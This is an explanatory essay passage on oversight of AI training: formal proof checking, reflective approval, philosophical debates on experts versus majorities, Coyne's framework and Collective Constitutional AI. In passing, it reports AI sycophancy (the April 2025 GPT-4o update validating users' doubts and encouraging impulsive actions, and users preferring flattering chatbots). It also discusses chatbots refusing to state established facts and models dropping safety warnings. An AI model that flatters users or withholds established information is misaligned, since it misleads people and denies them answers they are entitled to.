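Several experts can sometimes judge together what none of them could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary" labels, which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. When the model is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the expert ruled out its answer. If that happens on 10% of questions, the model must be wrong on about 30%, so the developer can estimate its accuracy without anyone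 supplying the correct answers.

Mathematics has a more powerful solution. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof fills about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could check by hand.

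Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct after running it through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have been proved incapable of accepting a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how OpenAI also put its results into Lean.

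A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how fluent or confident a proof sounds, so a model can't pass the check by being persuasive. Developers can train on these results without asking any rater, lay or expert, whether a proof is valid.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof checker confirmed the result. But Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem. Without that condition, the problem is much easier, and Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* (2025) reports that the AI had solved this easier version. For the Riemann hypothesis, the reviewers therefore confirmed that the theorem matched the original question and that the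 proof relied on no unproven assumptions.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands this proof. Experts still have to judge whether a shorter version explains the result well.

Other fields allow such a check only where someone can state precisely what counts as correct and a program can test every step against it. Software often meets this condition in part. A programmer can specify that no customer may read another's records and have a computer prove that the code obeys the rule, but the computer can't determine whether the rules cover everything that matters. In medicine, a computer could verify that six 2.5 mg tablets make a 15 mg dose, but it could not deduce that patients should take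 that dose weekly, because that knowledge comes from trials and from the harm daily doses have done. Fiction has no specification to check against, and a forecast can be checked only after the event, which may be too late to train on.

### What a person would approve on reflection

All these kinds of help aim at the verdict a person would give with more knowledge and more time. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed making that verdict the target itself. His "approval-directed" agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. If $R$ stands for the way the overseer reflects, the agent chooses

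$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{approval}_{R}(a)\big]$$

Nobody can reflect at length on every output, so the agent has to predict the judgement that reflection would produce. A developer could have raters consider a sample of outputs slowly and with help, then train a reward model on their verdicts. Christiano and colleagues later suggested extending this to harder questions through iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones.

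Considered judgement would correct factual mistakes, such as a wrong daily dose, without letting a pharmacist set the patient's priorities. Someone who understands the risks of a treatment may still reasonably refuse it.

The difficulty is choosing $R$, since people can reflect alone or in company, for an hour or a year, and can hear the arguments in different orders. Most sensible methods should lead to the same answer about the dose of a drug, because leaflets, pharmacists and medical records all convey the same facts. No such shared facts settle whether a chatbot should be blunt with a frightened patient. A rater might favour bluntness after a month with people who had ignored a gentle warning, but tact after a month with people whom a harsh warning had scared away from treatment. In either case, the rater would have thought carefully and learned something true.

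Small changes in method matter even for factual questions. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. Talking to the model then multiplied their odds on its preferred answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 for the other participants. A participant who started at 50% would end up 74% sure in the first group and 83% sure in the second.

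A developer can test for this by randomly assigning raters to different methods of reflection and comparing their verdicts. If the verdicts agree across methods, the choice of method matters little and the shared verdict is a reasonable target. If they differ, averaging them would only produce a compromise, as it did with the three psychiatrists' scores. The developer then has to choose a method, and cannot settle the choice by asking raters to reflect on it, because their answer may depend on the method they use to reflect.

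## When does a majority have the right to decide, whatever the experts say?

Help can bring lay raters' factual judgements closer to experts', but some disagreements remain. After reading the leaflet and talking to a pharmacist, raters may all agree that patients take methotrexate weekly and still disagree about whether a chatbot should answer dosage questions at all. More facts about the drug would not settle that. The developer still has to choose a rule, and so needs to know whose view should prevail. Philosophers have argued about this since ancient Athens, mostly using doctors, wine and governments as examples.

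### The doctor before a jury of children

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that cookery is a kind of flattery that imitates medicine. The cook claims to know which foods are healthy but aims at immediate pleasure, whereas the doctor aims at what is best for the body. He says the doctor would starve to death if the two had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over who understood food better.

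Later in the dialogue, Socrates predicts that if he is ever tried, he will be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter things, while the cook has given them all kinds of treats. The doctor can only reply that he did it for their health, and Socrates asks how loud the outcry would be. An Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death in 399 BC.

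The story's point about evidence is sound. If people can't tell what is good for them from what is pleasant, their approval doesn't show that something is good for them. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who rated flattering advice higher were in much the same position as the children.

But the children know better than the doctor how much the treatment hurts. They are wrong only about whether it harmed them. A developer who ignored lay raters altogether would lose their accurate complaints as well as their mistaken ones.

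Plato also makes the case easy by telling his readers which man is the doctor. A quack whose bitter drinks did nothing could offer the same defence, and the children couldn't tell the difference. Socrates says it takes a doctor or a trainer to see that some healthy-looking people are ill. Anyone who can't see the illness will also struggle to see who cures it. Even a jury that picked out the real doctor would have learned only whom to ask about health, and adults are entitled to hear a doctor's advice and still eat the cake.

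### Judges of taste and pleasure

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, whom he tries to identify by their sound sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparable works and lack of prejudice. He starts from the familiar view that all tastes are equally right because beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, but he thinks nobody would take seriously a reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton.

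He illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and a key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key proves that the tasters noticed something real, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. For that, Hume relies on his belief that human nature is nearly the same in everyone, so other people would also mind the leather if they could taste it. Similarly, the count of clichés in the fiction experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues shows that the phrases were there, but not that every reader should dislike them.

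Hume calls the question of how to find such critics "embarrassing". He answers that whether someone has good sense and lacks prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also relies on the test of time, since readers in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after readers in Athens and Rome did. A developer who has to choose raters this month cannot use that test.

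Hume writes that many people who notice little beauty on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. Developers could test whether the same is true of faults by marking the clichés in a passage, showing it again to the lay raters who liked it, and counting how many change their minds. Those who change their minds had missed something that matters to them, while those who still like the passage may just differ from the experts in taste. Hume calls such differences blameless, as when a reader prefers Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and says no standard can settle them.

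Hume also requires critics to put themselves in the position of a work's intended audience, so a novelist who marked down a bedtime story for its short sentences would fail his test.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill offered a qualification that looks easier to check. Only people who know both of two pleasures can judge which is better, and if they disagree, the majority among them decides. A fool may be content, but unlike Socrates, he knows only one side of the comparison.

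Mill's rule therefore keeps the majority vote but restricts who can take part. The restriction is hard to apply because he requires voters to have tried both pleasures and to be equally capable of enjoying them. He believes that someone who once loved the higher pleasures but settles for the lower ones has already lost the capacity for the higher, so a lifelong reader of difficult novels who now prefers thrillers no longer gets a vote. We learn little from the result if people can be disqualified for how they vote. People who know both sides may also have chosen to learn about one of them because they already liked it, as students of creative writing presumably did.

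Without that restriction, Mill's rule can favour flattery when applied to chatbots. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the people who tried all three chatbots most often wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Mill could reply that a short chat is too little time to get to know a chatbot, and that people often choose a more immediate good even when they know it is the lesser one. A fairer test would give people several weeks with each chatbot before asking which they prefer. Even then, the result would show which chatbot people find better to live with, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to impose that chatbot on those who prefer another.

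### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that those who know best therefore have the right to rule. He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the better ones, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority, which he defines as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Even a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent.

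His comparison with religion shows the problem. If one religion were true and knowledge conferred authority, its followers could rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt that it is true. The followers of every religion believe that theirs is the true one.

Estlund's remedy is to require that any claim to rule have a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. He thinks that no proposal to give power to the wise would pass this test. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers giving more political influence to educated people, or to economists. Such a group might share some trait that distorts its moral judgement enough to outweigh the benefit of its education. Researchers can correct for race, class, gender and religion, but only because people eventually noticed that those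 mattered. Estlund argues that a reasonable citizen could suspect another hidden bias, and that this is enough to defeat the group's claim, though he doesn't say that such a bias exists.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a far better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that the acceptability test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

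Caplan's first point is a fair objection to anyone who thinks numbers are enough, but Estlund doesn't think that. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, we could decide elections by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally by giving no one any influence. People want their views to count because they expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent. His model is a jury, whose verdict binds even when it is wrong, because its procedure tends to reach the truth and is acceptable to reasonable people. Jurors hear evidence, watch lawyers test it, and discuss it together.

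Raters who compare two answers in a couple of minutes do none of this, so Estlund's argument gives a majority of them no more authority than it gives a panel of pharmacists.

His account of why juries bind people probably doesn't carry over to chatbots either. He argues that authority can exist without consent where refusing to consent would be wrong. A world without public courts would be a humanitarian disaster, so people would be wrong to refuse to commit themselves to a decent justice system. It is much harder to argue that someone would be wrong to reject a panel's decision about how a chatbot should talk.

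### A right not to be governed badly

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, tries to defend rule by the knowledgeable without committing Estlund's fallacy. He agrees that expertise doesn't make anyone boss, but argues that incompetence should disqualify people from being boss. Under his "competence principle", it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously alter their prospects, as a result of an incompetently made decision.

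Brennan imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway. He argues that even if the defendant is guilty, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, and the state would be wrong to enforce it. Likewise, a physician who chose a prescription by reading the letters in a witch doctor's alphabet soup would do wrong even if they spelled the right drug. Brennan thinks voters who know nothing about the issues treat their fellow citizens in the same way, and he would require voters to pass an exam before voting.

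Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that no voter exam would satisfy every reasonable person. But neither does the voting age, which excludes some well-informed seventeen-year-olds and admits many ignorant adults. He considers this a real injustice, though not a horrible one, and thinks enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries would be worse. He prefers an exam to universal suffrage because he thinks the exam is like the voting age, while universal suffrage is like enforcing those verdicts. He admits that a ruling party could corrupt the exam, and suggests trying it in one small place first.

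In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue that choosing voters by their observed competence will often itself produce a biased electorate. The same could happen with raters. Suppose half of a population has easy access to doctors and half does not, and that 60% of the first half and 20% of the second pass a test of medical knowledge. Three quarters of those who pass will then have easy access to doctors. The people who pass would be better than the others at spotting a wrong dose, but probably worse at judging how often a chatbot should tell people to see a doctor, because few of them know what it is like to have none nearby.

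A general election can't separate those two questions, because each voter casts one ballot on everything, but a developer can ask pharmacists about the dose and the public about the referral rule. This makes the dispute between Estlund and Brennan less stark for chatbots than for governments. Brennan's principle counts against letting unaided lay raters decide doses, and Estlund's counts against letting pharmacists decide everything else.

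The public can also deliberately hand a question to experts. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we don't have to choose between democracy and rule by the knowledgeable, because representative democracy, when it works well, can put competent people in charge without provoking Estlund's objections. Similarly, a representative panel might decide that a chatbot should follow pharmacists on doses, which would give the pharmacists a mandate in addition to their knowledge.

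### Does a chatbot need anyone's permission?

Estlund and Brennan write about governments, which can put people in prison. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a drug dose doesn't force anyone to do anything, and its user can close the window or try another chatbot.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that such calls don't answer any real demand for legitimacy, and that broad participation duplicates existing forms of government, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

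His objection about resources is plausible, because an open consultation on a chatbot's rules would mostly attract people with free time and strong opinions. The point about existing government is also partly right, since laws on medicines and defamation already apply to what companies publish. But the law leaves much open, including how a chatbot should handle a disputed political question, and somebody at the company will decide such questions if nobody else does.

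The objection about legitimacy is strongest when users can leave. But people may have nowhere else to go if a clinic replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, or a benefits office uses one to explain who qualifies for help. The chatbot's rules can then affect their prospects much as an official's decision would. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats eight common arguments against democratising AI as "traps" that look convincing at first but rest on misconceptions.

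### Four questions and whose answer counts

Coyne's method is for developers to decide whom to consult on each question by first asking what would make an answer right. If an answer would be right regardless of what anyone thinks, they should consult people who know the facts. If its rightness consists in what a community believes or values, they should find out what that community thinks. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, either the designers or representatives of the public may decide.

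Three further considerations help to choose between the designers and the public. Companies own their models and have a reputation at stake, which favours letting the designers decide, at least on style. If the designers decide, it is also clear who is responsible for any harm. But for decisions with a large effect on society, the need for democratic legitimacy favours the public. Coyne applies the method to four examples.

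| Question | Whose verdict counts, according to Coyne | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers', perhaps informed by what customers like | No fact settles it, and the model is theirs |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | The public's, as a binding decision | There is a fact, but refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy |
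| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The community's, as evidence of its standards | Offensiveness depends on those standards |
| Is the model right about a medication dose? | That of people who know | There is a clear fact, and designers have no special knowledge of it |

The last answer is the most secure, though choosing a dose can depend on preference as well as fact. A pharmacist can say how much of a painkiller is safe. Within that range, a larger dose may bring both more relief and more drowsiness, and the patient decides how much drowsiness to accept.

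Tone is a less convincing case. Coyne says outsiders have no standing on questions of style because of the designers' property rights. That seems right for exclamation marks. But OpenAI's own testers saw a problem of tone in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which turned out to validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions. A confident tone can also make a wrong dose more believable. Owning a model doesn't entitle a company to mislead people with it, any more than owning a newspaper does. Designers can reasonably decide style by themselves only where it has little effect on what users believe or do, and someone has to test how much effect it has.

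The election example combines the question of who won with the question of what a chatbot should say about it. Joe Biden won in 2020, and under Coyne's own first criterion, people who know the facts would settle that question. The public might have a claim to decide whether a chatbot should volunteer political opinions, for example about abortion. But a vote to make it withhold an established result would deny information to everyone who asks, including those who voted against the rule. If 55% of a panel could impose silence about one election, another panel could do the same for vaccines. It is also unclear which public should vote, since people outside the United States ask about American elections too.

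A majority vote can fail to identify an offensive word when the group it targets is small. Suppose a slur targets 2% of the population, and everyone in that group finds it offensive, as do 20% of everyone else. In a perfectly representative survey, only about 22% of respondents would object, so a developer who kept only the majority's answer would conclude that the word is not offensive.

Coyne would keep the percentage, and he notes that people outside a group often can't foresee what will harm it. But the percentage is only evidence of opinion. Someone with authority still has to decide how many objections are enough and whether the 2% should count for more. That decision also depends on context, since a user who asks for the exact words of a song is in a different position from one who comes across a slur in a recipe.

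### Conditions for relying on a majority

These arguments suggest when a developer can defend doing what most raters approve of, even if experts would have preferred something else. First, the matter should be one of shared preference or public choice, such as whether a general chatbot should open with a greeting. A majority can't settle a factual question such as whether antibiotics cure colds, because the drugs don't cure colds even if raters vote 80 to 20 that they do.

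Voters should also represent the people who will live with the result, who may not be the general public. Suppose a benefits office asks a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 adults how its chatbot should treat claimants, and 5% of adults claim benefits. Only 50 of the voters would depend on the chatbot. The other 950 might prefer it to question every claim sternly, since this wouldn't affect them. Random selection from the whole population, which Coyne considers a basis for authority, would fail here.

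Raters also need to understand what they are deciding, and preference labels make this hard. A rater picks one of two replies, but the model learns a general habit. For example, a warning about mixing two medicines might matter to only one reader in 200. In each comparison, nearly every rater could reasonably find it a distraction and choose the reply without it. A model trained on those choices would stop giving the warning. The same raters might be appalled if asked directly whether chatbots should keep quiet about dangerous combinations, so their choices between replies don't show that they approve of the rule the model learns.

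Majorities make mistakes, so it should be possible to undo the damage their decisions cause. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. But restoring an earlier setting doesn't reverse harm the change has already caused. If most users found suggestions to call a crisis line patronising and a company removed them, it could put the suggestions back the following week, but that would be too late for anyone who had needed the number in the meantime.

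Finally, no minority should be seriously harmed. Most people might like answers full of tables and decorative symbols, but a blind user's software may read each symbol aloud. Taken literally, this condition would rule out every vote, because somebody always loses. Coyne mentions a common defence of majority rule, that people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. A person with a 40% chance of losing each of ten unrelated votes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten. But blind users could lose every vote about formatting, because the same majority would win each time. They need separate protection, such as a plain-text option that no vote can remove.

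### What one person asks for

Often no vote is needed. If 60% of people prefer short answers, that is a reason for a developer to make them the default, but not a reason to send a short answer to somebody who has asked for a long one. Brennan, who would take the vote from ignorant citizens, also holds that people have a basic right to decide for themselves, though not for others. A nutritionist may not force a diet on someone who would benefit from it, and presumably a majority of the neighbours may not either.

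Individual settings therefore reduce the number of questions that a majority has to answer. If everyone gets the same tone, a 60–40 split leaves 40% of users dissatisfied, whereas a menu of tones could satisfy nearly all users. The majority's preference still matters for defaults, since many people never open the menu, and for outputs that affect somebody besides the user. For example, a user who wants help threatening a former partner can't consent on the partner's behalf.

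A wish also has to be the user's own. Someone who asks a chatbot to be encouraging about their first novel has made a choice, and may know that the praise is generous. Someone who only clicked on warmer answers has not asked for flattery, and a developer who treats the clicks as a request is guessing. Neither kind of preference changes the facts. For example, a patient can choose to hear about methotrexate in gentle or blunt language, but the dose is weekly either way.

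### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers have experimented with letting the public choose a model's rules instead of rating its answers one by one. In the best-known case, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants were chosen to resemble the country's population. They used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They contributed more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

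The organisers used Polis, which ranks statements by their support across groups rather than by overall support. It sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike and, roughly, multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group makes up 70% of participants and 80% of it supports a statement, while only 20% of the other group does. Overall support is 62%, but the product is just 0.16. A statement that 60% of each group supports has a product of 0.36, so it would rank higher despite having slightly less support overall. This protects a minority large and united enough for the software to identify, but it would do little for the 2% whom a slur targets.

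The organisers merged similar statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a written "constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each set of principles, using its constitutional method, in which a language model rates the responses.

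Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. It did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and people found it equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

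The exercise shows that ordinary people's principles can produce a capable model, but it only partly meets the conditions for majority approval. The public can properly choose a chatbot's principles, but here Americans were choosing for a product with users in many other countries. Participants also voted on general statements without seeing how a model would apply them, so two people who both support "be impartial" may expect different answers about an election.

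Coyne thinks this approach probably mixes evidence with authority, because the model extends the judgement of a representative body instead of the designers'. The body's authority depended on what Anthropic did with the result. Anthropic later added a principle from this project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but it chose that principle itself and could have chosen none. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that participation in an OpenAI programme funding experiments in public input was purely advisory and that the company kept the power to decide. A panel's majority would have a right to decide only if the developer named the questions in advance and committed itself to following the answers, including those it disliked.
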